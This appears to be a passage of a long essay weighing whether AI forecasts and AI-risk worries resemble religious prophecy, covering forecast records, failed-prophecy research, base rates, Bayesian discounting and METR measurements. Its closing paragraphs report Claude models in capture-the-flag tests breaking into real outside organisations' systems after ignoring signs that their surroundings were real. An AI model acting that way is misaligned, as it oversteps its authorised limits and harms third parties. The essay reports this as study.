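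Many people suspect that forecasters choose a date just before they expect to die, so that the technology will arrive in time to save them. An editor of *Wired* called this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan. Only 12 (22%) placed AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. In an informal count from the same database, which assumed that people live to 80, 31 predictions fell before the forecaster's death and 34 after it.

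AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reaches a similar conclusion by another method. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI was −0.017, or almost zero. If people's forecasts reflected a wish for AI to arrive just in time for them, older forecasters would have predicted a much shorter wait than younger ones.

The suspicion of wishful thinking may be better founded for predictions of mind uploading. The computer scientist Pattie Maes reportedly compared public predictions of uploading with the years the forecasters would turn seventy and found that they matched, but nobody kept her data. AI Impacts points out that wishful thinking would be more likely about uploading than about human-level AI, since uploading might save a person from death and human-level AI by itself would not. If so, the bias would affect hopeful writers more than people who expect AI to kill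 them.

Some people also suspect that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, soon enough to be exciting but too late for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

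Armstrong and Sotala reached that conclusion by misreading a spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded how people arrived at a prediction, not whether they were experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong redid the analysis with better categories. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The data are sparse, but people who work on AGI seem to expect it sooner. This might be wishful thinking, or people who already expect AGI soon might choose to work on it.

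In 1993, Vinge forecast superintelligence within thirty years, a typical span for such forecasts. That period ended in 2023 without a superintelligence. But he also gave an outer limit, which CDAMM reports as 2030, so his forecast has not yet entirely failed.

More recent forecasters have published their changes of mind as they made them. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the year by which team members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland thought AGI was 50% likely to have arrived. The team later reconstructed Kokotajlo's 2018 figure from a different estimate he had made.

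| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

In the winter of 2025–26, the team moved its dates later, and newspapers treated this as a failed prophecy. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had delayed its "doom timeline". The team replied that it had never been confident of 2027. The *AI 2027* scenario had used the year the team thought most likely, which can be well before the year by which an event is 50% likely. Still, the team should have expected readers to remember the year in the title.

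The dates then moved earlier. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had brought forward his estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the team shortened its timelines slightly again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

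They explained that the evaluation group METR had estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The team calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 52 years in 2018 to about five in January 2026, and Lifland's fell from 39 years in 2021 to nine, which does not fit the idea that AI is always twenty years away. These revisions also look unlike those of Miller's followers, who moved their date only after it had passed. The forecasters moved theirs in both directions, before any deadline, in response to evidence that others can examine. Still, they now expect a sudden and total transformation very soon, so they fit Cohn's criterion of imminence better than before.

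Other risk advocates think they have gone too far. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that a plan is bad if it would fail with superintelligence arriving in 2027, and equally bad if it would fail with a later arrival. Miller's followers, by contrast, had no plan for what to do if Christ did not return on October 22, 1844, as they expected.

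### When prophecies fail

Critics who expect AI forecasts to fail may also expect the forecasters to believe them more strongly afterwards. That idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had secretly joined Dorothy Martin's group, which expected flying saucers to rescue its members before the flood she had predicted for December 21, 1954. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. According to the book, her followers became more convinced than ever and began eagerly seeking converts, which they had hardly done before.

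The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. It also persuaded many scholars of religion that failed prophecies seldom destroy a movement. In a review, Dawson (1999) warned against relying too much on this one small group, but agreed that many groups survive failed prophecies.

Most of the book's story now looks false. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, the independent scholar Thomas Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly opened papers to show that the group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. Laughead had sent letters to editors and publishers, and a magazine had printed them. Martin had tried to win over so many local schoolchildren that parents and the police complained. After the prophecy failed, she recanted and the group broke up.

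The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin believed that Riecken was a very important spiritual figure. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, she cheered up and wrote down the message about the light.

AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'* reports that Poulomi Saha, a Berkeley scholar writing a book about cults, accuses Kelly of choosing his evidence selectively. This criticism may affect how harshly one should judge the researchers' motives. But the researchers' own notes describe vigorous efforts to win converts before the flood was due, which their book played down.

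Later studies of other groups also tend to contradict the book. When researchers followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group through failed predictions of the apocalypse, neither responded as Festinger's theory required, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses sought fewer converts after their predictions failed. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly challenges the general view that such movements survive, though the title is too strong, since the Jehovah's Witnesses still exist. He argues elsewhere that scholars overestimated survival because existing groups are easier to find and study than dissolved ones.

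We therefore can't safely assume that AI forecasters will cling to their beliefs if 2027 passes quietly. In 2025 they moved their dates later when progress seemed slow, which suggests that they would revise their views again. But their forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody substantially slows development. If companies slow down a little and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecasters could say that their warnings had worked, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from Martin's announcement that her group's light had stopped the flood. The forecasters could make the distinction easier by saying now how large a slowdown would excuse a missed date.

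## Does resemblance to religion count against a prediction?

Critics who compare expectations about AGI to religion usually want people to trust those expectations less. Even a close resemblance does not justify distrust without a further argument, because a true prediction can look very much like a false one.

### Where a belief comes from

The chemist August Kekulé said he had worked out that benzene molecules are rings after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. The dream is no reason to reject the ring structure, which chemists have since confirmed by experiment. Judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that the Singularity won't happen because the idea comes from the Book of Revelation.

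Origins can matter in another way, though. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe, correctly, that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. A woman who discovered that she held this belief only because someone had slipped her the pill should stop relying on it until she had checked a history book, since the pill would have convinced her even if Napoleon had won. This is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is suspect if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Finding this out removes a reason for confidence, but does not show that the belief is false.

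To debunk expectations about AGI, a critic has to show that people would hold them even if AGI were going to do nothing remarkable. Some evidence supports this. According to *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, one-third of Americans think the world will end within their lifetime, and stories about its end appear throughout history and across the globe. Many people also badly want not to die. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski counted four ways in which a superintelligence is supposed to let them avoid it. It could keep their bodies young, scan their brains into a computer, or rebuild the dead from other people's memories. Fourth, if the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it might have kept a backup of them.

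A general appetite for such stories does not explain why someone expects the end to come from AI rather than from a comet. It also matters whether the belief responds to evidence. The pill-taker's belief does not, but the AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions, which an appetite alone can hardly explain. Debunking works better against the hope of living for a thousand years than against the fear of being killed by a machine, because more people want the first to happen. It works only against people who have no other grounds for their belief, since anyone who has them can go back to them, as the woman with the history book can.

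### Did the idea of progress come from Christianity?

Some critics trace expectations about AI to Christianity by way of the modern belief in progress. The German philosopher Karl Löwith made the classic case for the first step, from Christianity to the belief in progress, in *Meaning in History* (1949). He argued that the ancient Greeks mostly saw history as a cycle, while Jews and Christians gave it a direction and a final goal. Modern thinkers such as Condorcet, Comte and Marx kept the direction and the goal but dropped God. In Marx, for instance, the working class takes the place of the chosen people, and communism replaces the kingdom of God. Löwith thought this left modern people with a hope whose original grounds they no longer accepted.

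Hughes, a transhumanist, agrees with part of this. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, he writes that before the Enlightenment people expressed the wish to transform human life only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practices, and that the Enlightenment then channelled this wish into science and politics. But he does not think Christianity was the only source of the wish.

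Hans Blumenberg attacked Löwith's approach in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). "Secularisation" was once a legal term for the seizure of church property, and Blumenberg thought that historians who used it were in effect accusing modern thinkers of theft, so they had to identify the stolen idea, show that it had belonged to the church, and explain how it changed hands. He did not think they could do this for progress, which had sources of its own. Astronomers, for example, had learned that they needed observations collected over many generations, and seventeenth-century writers had argued about whether they could surpass the ancients.

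Blumenberg conceded that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole was for. When they stopped accepting Christianity's answer, they kept asking the question. They stretched the modest idea of progress until it seemed to provide a new answer, which Blumenberg called "reoccupation".

Blumenberg's idea fits the writing about AGI rather well. The forecast that computers will help to design better computers has its own grounds, including decades of measurements. The further forecast that this process will abolish death and wake up the universe is an answer to questions that chip design doesn't raise. If Blumenberg is right, readers should be more suspicious of the grander forecast, even when both appear in the same book.

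Historians still disagree about Löwith and Blumenberg, but forecasters don't need to settle that dispute, because a wish with mystical origins can still come true. Cegłowski points out in his talk that physicists have found a way to turn other metals into gold, as the alchemists hoped to do, though the gold is radioactive and has attracted little interest.

### The record of failed predictions

A critic can point out, without appealing to a prediction's origins, that people have predicted the end of the world many times and it has not ended. Forecasters would call these end-times predictions a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to estimate a base rate for judging a new one.

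In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) imagined a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. If people prepare, he says, they will have heaven on earth and may spread across the galaxy, but if they don't, they will all die, or worse. Briggs thought that most arguments for investing heavily in AI alignment had this form, and he gave them almost no weight because all the earlier arguments like this had been wrong. He would also give little weight to surveys of experts, since people who deferred to the experts within earlier movements had been wrong too.

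In his essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the base rate. It estimates the chance of something that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 200 failures, it gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about 0.5%.

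However, the formula treats the 200 predictions as independent tries. Most of them came from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and many reinterpreted the same few books. If they amounted to five independent tries, the formula would give 1 in 7, or about 14%. Neither figure is a serious estimate of the risk from AI, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on how many predictions are counted as independent.

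Cegłowski makes a similar argument without numbers. Suppose people in funny robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take what he calls the inside view, you question them about their reasons for an hour, and they convince you completely. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult. Cegłowski trusts the outside view partly because he is easily persuaded, so finding an argument convincing gives him little evidence that it is right. When he lived in Vermont, he used to listen to radio interviews with conspiracy theorists while driving home at night, and would pull over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him.

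*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, answers the talk point by point. It accepts that an odd appearance is evidence against an idea, but holds that it matters much less once you have heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. They had to look at the engineering to win. Similarly, religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and people can tell them apart only by their arguments and results.

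This is right for people who can assess the engineering. Cegłowski argued that he might not be able to assess it, and most people are in his position with superintelligence. They have to rely on appearances, or on others who understand the subject and have no stake in the answer.

Much of the rest of Cegłowski's outside view concerns the effects of believing in superintelligence. He complains that the belief makes rich men think they are Batman and distracts programmers from surveillance and poverty. These may be good reasons to dislike the belief, but they are not evidence against it. MIRI remarks that nobody would set the budget for nuclear security by how much they liked the temperament of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

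In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* approvingly repeated the description of AI risk in Cegłowski's talk as "completely inaccessible to experiment". His sentence continues "given our current technology". That technology has changed a great deal in the ten years since, and researchers now test working AI systems for some of the behaviour he considered beyond experiment.

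### How large should the discount be?

Bayes' rule can show how much a prediction's resemblance to religion should lower someone's estimate of its probability. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, or odds of 1 to 4. She then notices that the warnings have the form of an end-times story, and guesses that 30% of true warnings about catastrophes have this form, compared with 90% of false ones. The form is therefore a third as likely if the warning is true as if it is false (30 ÷ 90), so she divides her odds by three. This gives odds of 1 to 12, or a probability of about 8%.

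She then considers specific evidence. Suppose experimental results are six times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. She multiplies her odds by six, which raises them to 1 to 2. The table also shows a more sceptical reader, who starts at 1%. All the numbers are invented.

| | Worried reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 1% |
| After noticing the likeness (odds ÷ 3) | 8% | 0.3% |
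| After the experimental results (odds × 6) | 33% | 2% |

The resemblance to religion lowers both estimates, but a moderately strong piece of evidence raises them by more. The readers still end far apart because they started far apart, and the resemblance doesn't settle that earlier disagreement.

Each reader should apply the discount only once. If the worried reader went on to read Geraci, Cegłowski, Briggs and Thelot, and divided her odds by three after each, she would end at about 0.3%. But all four describe much the same likeness, so after the first, the others give her little new evidence. For the same reason, a reader who took her starting figure from the record of failed prophecies has already counted the likeness and should not discount for it again.

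The guess of 30% for true warnings may also be too low. If AI were about to kill everyone, an accurate warning would have to mention enormous stakes and the need to act quickly, so it would sound like an end-times story. If 85% of true warnings about AI and 90% of false ones sounded like that, the resemblance would hardly change the odds that a warning is true. Features that a true warning doesn't need, such as a reward for believers or a central role for the speaker's own small group, are more suspicious.

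### Which past cases are similar?

A 70-year-old marathon runner who smokes belongs to one group with a high death rate and another with a low one, so an insurer's estimate of the runner's risk depends on which group it uses. AI also belongs to many classes, and Briggs's opponents quickly proposed others.

A reasonable way to choose is to ask why the earlier predictions failed and whether the same cause applies now. William Miller's prediction failed because the Book of Daniel does not contain the date of the Second Coming. His failure is strong evidence against other dates calculated from scripture, but much weaker evidence against predictions made by another method.

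The track record of a prediction's method therefore matters more than whether the prediction resembles a religious story. Critics who accept dire warnings about the climate but not about AI can point out that 10 of 17 older climate projections closely matched the warming that followed. AI researchers, by contrast, have often promised too much. A 1973 British report found that most of them were disappointed with the previous 25 years, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, on which the government spent $850 million, fizzled out in 1992. This record is a fair reason to distrust confident dates. But AI has also repeatedly beaten forecasters' expectations in recent years, so forecasts about AI do not always err by promising too much. The climate models' success at predicting temperatures also does not confirm the most extreme claims about what warming will do to civilisation.

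Fears about AI resemble fears about earlier technologies more closely than they resemble religious prophecies. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, finds no popular fear of technological catastrophe in the early Industrial Revolution. He dates the first to the years after 1918, when politicians and writers expected new weapons to destroy civilisation in the next war. People later feared worldwide nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, exhausted mines, nuclear winter, and a planet too hot to live on, and now they fear AI.

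Landau-Taylor thinks these fears develop in much the same way. Careful thinkers argue that something would end civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right. Some of them then describe, on much weaker grounds, how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists spread this scenario without its caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, though often nobody has refuted the original argument.

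The pattern is real, but the fears on his list failed to come true for different reasons. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s, but he underestimated how much food farmers could grow. Human Progress, a website that publishes optimistic writing about economic growth, compares Yudkowsky to Ehrlich and calls both fatalists. Warnings about smog and the ozone layer look exaggerated now partly because people believed them, and governments made factories clean their smoke and replaced the chemicals responsible. The prediction of nuclear winter has not been tested, since nobody has fought a nuclear war, and some climate scientists still defend it.

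The politicians of the 1930s correctly predicted that bombers would burn Europe's cities, although they exaggerated in expecting the end of European civilisation. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population. Someone taught only that such fears are always exaggerated would have been badly prepared for the war.

Landau-Taylor sensibly advises readers to judge each warning about AI on its technical merits rather than dismiss it unheard, and to insist on an argument that the disaster is coming soon as well as that it is possible. He adds that the technology of 2026 does not seem especially close to destroying civilisation, but he gives little technical argument for this himself.

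Others compare AI with disasters that did happen. One reply to Briggs imagined a physicist in 1942 saying that atomic weapons are coming, and a doctor in January 2020 saying that a new disease could kill millions. It also imagined an Aztec in 1519 who hears that strangers have landed in giant boats. He knows that the sun has always risen despite his priests' repeated warnings that it might not, but two years later the strangers take his capital.

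These cases show that people who have heard many false alarms can still face a real disaster. They do not give a base rate, because whoever picked them already knew how they ended. A fair count would also include 1976, when American officials had more than 40 million people vaccinated against swine flu for fear of a pandemic that never came.

MIRI mentions another class, the great transformations of the past, such as the invention of agriculture and industrialisation. An English weaver in 1770 might have thought he was hearing about heaven if someone had told him that his descendants would cross the Atlantic in an afternoon and expect all their children to grow up. Agriculture and industrialisation make two such changes in about 12,000 years, or one every 6,000 years. Such changes are rare, but they have happened, unlike the Second Coming. Both took generations, however, so they give little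 support to the expectation that AI will transform the world in a year.

### A record that only survivors can keep

Replying to Briggs, Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that nobody could look up a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

Suppose that on each of a thousand inhabited planets, a prophet announces that everyone there will die within the year. If half the prophets are right, 500 planets survive, and if only one is right, 999 do. In both cases, the historians on every surviving planet write that the prophecy failed, so they can't tell from their own archives how often such prophecies come true.

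Readers of the essay disputed how much follows from this. A planet is about twice as likely to have any historians left if nearly all the prophets are wrong (999 against 500). Someone who treats her own survival as evidence can therefore take a little comfort from it. Philosophers have not settled whether she should treat it as evidence, given that she could not have observed anything else.

In either case, the argument applies to fewer predictions than it may seem to, because most failed prophets did not predict that everyone would die. Miller's followers expected to meet Christ, and the famines that Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of witnesses, so those failures count in full. Survivors would also probably find traces of events that nearly killed all humans, and scientists know of few. At most, the argument removes a reason for reassurance, but it is not a reason to think that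 extinction is likely.

### The same discount for paradise

People have predicted paradise about as often as destruction, and neither has come. Cegłowski recalls that people under communism had to put up with shortages because their leaders were busy fixing the world and promised that everyone would be comfortable afterward. He hears the same promise from people who give superintelligence priority over malaria and poverty.

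Anyone who discounts the fear of AGI because it resembles religion should therefore discount the hope as well. The forecaster in the earlier numerical example gave a very good outcome 36%, a catastrophe 24% and everything else 40%. If she divides the weight of both extremes by three and leaves the rest alone, the weights become 12, 8 and 40, so a very good outcome falls to 20% and a catastrophe to 13%. The ratio between the two is still three to two. Andreessen called the worriers a cult in an essay that promised AI would save the world, so if he discounts their prediction for resembling religion, he should discount his own too.

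If anything, the record of failed predictions counts more against the hope of utopia than against the fear of catastrophe. No prediction of paradise has come true, and survivorship bias can't explain this, because people in paradise would be there to write about it.

Giving less probability to both utopia and catastrophe leaves more for other outcomes, but those include changes as large as industrialisation. The belief that life will go on much as it is now also needs checking. Some people may hold it because it is comfortable, and over the past two centuries it has usually been right about the next year but wrong about the next hundred. Bertrand Russell illustrated the risk of expecting the future to resemble the past with a chicken that expects food from the farmer who has fed it every day of its life, and who eventually wrings its neck.

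### Correcting for bias

James Hughes takes the resemblance to religion seriously but does not treat it as decisive. Hughes starts from research on ordinary dangers. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed in 1987 that people's cultural outlook, such as how egalitarian or individualist they are, affects which technologies they fear, and later studies supported him on nuclear power, handguns and genetically modified food. Hughes thinks millenarian habits of mind distort people's judgement more deeply when the danger threatens the whole species.

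His chapter, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, recommends watching for the four errors described earlier to separate a sound assessment of a danger from its "psycho-cultural baggage". He also lectured on the same subject at Oxford, in *Avoiding millennialist cognitive biases* (2008).

In practice, someone with utopian leanings would look for ways a well-made AI could still do harm, and someone with apocalyptic leanings would look for ways a badly made one might turn out harmless. A fatalist would ask what could still change the outcome. Anyone who believed that only their own group could save the world would ask who else might save it. They would all then have to look at the evidence about AI itself.

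Even an openly religious person can use this advice. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, applies it to his fellow Mormons. He tells those who think dark prophecies must come true that some in scripture are meant as warnings. In the Book of Jonah, for example, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people change their ways and the city survives, so a list of failed predictions would include his.

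Hughes does not say how much to correct for optimism or pessimism, and the two corrections move a forecast in opposite directions. Someone who applied both equally, without knowing which bias she had, would end up with her original forecast. So his advice works best for finding the weak points in a particular forecast. For example, a forecaster who notices that her plan succeeds only if her own organisation builds AGI should check that assumption again.

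## How do risk advocates defend themselves against the charge?

Besides listing differences from religion and arguing about base rates, some risk advocates reply that the optimists are the ones relying on faith. Others admit that their movement could turn into a cult and say they are trying to prevent that. Many point to recent results from AI research, or to the variety of people who now share their worry.

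### Faith that things will turn out well

Yudkowsky applied the charge to his own early enthusiasm for building AI quickly in an October 2008 blog post, *Beyond the Reach of God*. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and had long since stopped believing in God. But he decided that his enthusiasm had depended on something similar, a feeling that everything would be all right in the end.

As a child, Yudkowsky expected God to step in only if things got bad enough. To show what a world without that protection is like, he uses the Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its neighbours are alive. These rules are enough to carry out any computation, so a large enough grid could in principle contain thinking creatures. A tyrant among them could murder a million others and live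 happily, because nothing in the rules protects the innocent. Yudkowsky thinks nothing in the laws of our own world does either.

He argues that many atheists have not really accepted it. They still feel that some outcomes are not allowed, and they trust democracy or technology to prevent them. He says he once "believed that the extinction of humanity was not allowed". On this view, someone certain that no new technology could ever do more harm than good is closer to religious faith than someone who fears one might.

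This is a good reply to people who rule out catastrophe altogether, but it doesn't answer someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand. A universe without a protector would also allow an asteroid to hit the Earth next week, but that is no reason to expect one. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he presents the exercise as something people need to do before they can argue about probabilities.

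A critic can also point to the end of the post, where Yudkowsky hopes that a superintelligence will make the future fairer. Children might still burn a finger, but cars would never run them over. This hope looks more religious than his fear. Having argued that nobody is looking after us, he wants people to build something that will, which is a good example of what Blumenberg called reoccupation. But Yudkowsky does not promise that they will succeed, and he warns that a single mistake could be fatal.

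The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this attitude in his January 2024 essay *Deep atheism and AI risk*. In his terms, shallow atheists reject a good God, while deep atheists also distrust whatever might take God's place, such as nature, tradition, teachers or intelligence itself. The distrust of intelligence matters most for AI, because it rules out the young Yudkowsky's assumption that any superintelligence would do what was right. On this view, a machine that began by valuing paperclips would not become kind through reasoning.

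Carlsmith admires much of Yudkowsky's writing, especially about death, but objects that a lack of guarantees is not evidence of danger. Someone who follows the evidence honestly may find that her parents are sensible, her government is competent and things will very probably be fine. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky sometimes blames wishful thinking when people have judged the evidence differently.

A deep atheist might answer that few possible outcomes are good, much as few arrangements of sand are sandcastles. Carlsmith replies that observation can quickly overturn such a starting assumption. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but seeing his car is enough to convince someone that its atoms are arranged as one.

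Constant vigilance also has drawbacks. A patient who checks everything her doctor tells her will have little time for anything else, and checking is worthwhile only if she is likely to do better than the doctor. Carlsmith suspects that Yudkowsky finds so few people to rely on partly because he ranks himself above nearly everyone.

Carlsmith also checked one of Yudkowsky's examples of nature's cruelty. Yudkowsky had written that when a biologist bred beetles for small populations, the adults evolved to eat more eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith found that in the paper Yudkowsky cited, these beetles ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the control group. He allows that the claim may come from a different paper. If it does not, Yudkowsky described nature as crueller than his evidence showed while warning people against wishful thinking.

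Deep atheists, who trust nothing, may also want to control everything. The economist Robin Hanson complains that people who warn about AI treat it as alien and want too much control over the values that will steer the future. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith finds parts of this complaint implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) explores an alternative he calls "optimistic cosmism", in which people value features of the universe that nobody would have expected in advance. Neither view includes an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

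### Admitting that a movement can become a cult

Yudkowsky conceded part of the critics' case in December 2007, sixteen years before Andreessen called the movement a cult. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* begins with a news report that Wikipedia's leading administrators had a secret mailing list and had banned a productive editor because one of them thought that anyone so productive must be a spy. He thought that any group with an unusual goal, good or bad, drifts towards behaving like a cult unless its members keep resisting, just as a cool house warms up in summer if the air conditioning is turned off.

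He therefore thinks we should ask how cultish a movement is, and in which parts, rather than whether it is a cult. Even scientists have this problem. A famous author may find it easier to get a paper accepted, and one remedy is to hide authors' names from reviewers. Making reason its cause does not protect a group either. Yudkowsky mentions one that became partly cultish even though its rallying cry was "Rationality! Reason! Objective reality!"

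A critic can answer that the warning did not work. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, looks at groups that grew out of the community around LessWrong. Several people told the magazine that the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected blog posts, provide the raw material for a cult. The article concludes that Yudkowsky does not want to lead one, since he keeps out of community-building, discourages social isolation and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But many people drawn to his writing are looking for an authority they can trust, and some of them end up following someone worse than him.

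This is a serious criticism of the community, but showing that the Sequences were to blame would require comparing it with other groups of young people who live and work together. The criticism also doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, since by Yudkowsky's own account a group can be right about its main idea and still become a cult.

Advocates who make this concession should be able to say what they do about it. They could point to the correction of Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI forecasts, or to the AI Futures Project's published revisions to its views. But people who correct one another's work may still have the same blind spots if they start from the same assumptions.

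Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned both optimists and pessimists against sounding religious. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says he dislikes how many well-known people, including heads of AI companies, talk about the world after AGI, as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thinks it is dangerous to see practical technical goals "in essentially religious terms". He also avoids saying much about uploaded minds and space travel, though he does not call them impossible. He thinks such talk makes the future sound like one small subculture's fantasy and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future people should want.

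In his 2026 essay, Amodei applies the same rule to fear. He uses "doomerism" for the belief that doom is inevitable, and also for thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious" way. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the loudest and called for extreme measures without enough evidence, and that this led to a backlash. In a footnote, he adds that prophecies of doom and of salvation are unhelpful for much the same reasons.

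The blog Continuations treats Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as a religious work, with a deep longing under its "veneer of rational argument". The risk advocate Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticizes Amodei for using the word "quasi-religious", which he calls an ad hominem attack. He thinks Amodei uses it to lower the standing of people more worried than Amodei is, without answering their arguments. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated campaign by powerful economic interests. He also says the most religious statement he had recently seen about AI came from Andreessen, who called it the "Philosopher's Stone".

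Amodei's own language also has religious echoes. He describes AI as a "rite of passage" with a far better world on the other side, and says that survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul". Thelot could easily fit this into his template of tribulation followed by utopia. But a forecaster can change his vocabulary without changing his forecast, so the presence or absence of religious words is weak evidence for or against the charge. Amodei's more useful advice is to admit uncertainty, keep government intervention as narrow as possible, and look for evidence in a way that could also show there is no danger.

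### What the recent evidence supports

Many advocates would rather discuss AI systems than the people who worry about them. Much of the evidence they cite comes from the evaluation group METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

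The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by about ten in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

The AI Futures Project relied on METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. That estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check the detailed analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic removed it from the public version.

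Critics dispute how much the time horizons mean:

- Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard, and that the tasks involve only software.
- Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer can score every task automatically, that no task requires working with anyone else, and that few of them punish mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and that they were not a representative group.
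- Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, discusses an estimate of 12 hours for one model whose margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.
- Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real, messy work, and that the gap between forecast and reality is growing.

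These are reasons to doubt particular dates, but not to doubt that AI is improving fast. Naam himself calls its real-world abilities impressive. Witkin says more broadly that we can learn almost nothing from METR's benchmark about whether AI will bring a catastrophe or a utopia. He is largely right, because the skill that lets a model finish a 27-hour programming job could also help it design a drug trial or break into a hospital's computers. The measurements do support what both the hopeful and the fearful assume, that AI is becoming powerful.

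Evidence about alignment bears more directly on the fear. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. TechSpot reports that the incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into another machine on a network and find hidden information. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

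In September, after disclosing a fourth incident, Anthropic published an assessment that called the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly, though the company found no attempt to hide what they had done. The people who set the task made the mistake of directing the models to a real target instead of a practice one, but well-behaved models would have stopped when they saw those signs.

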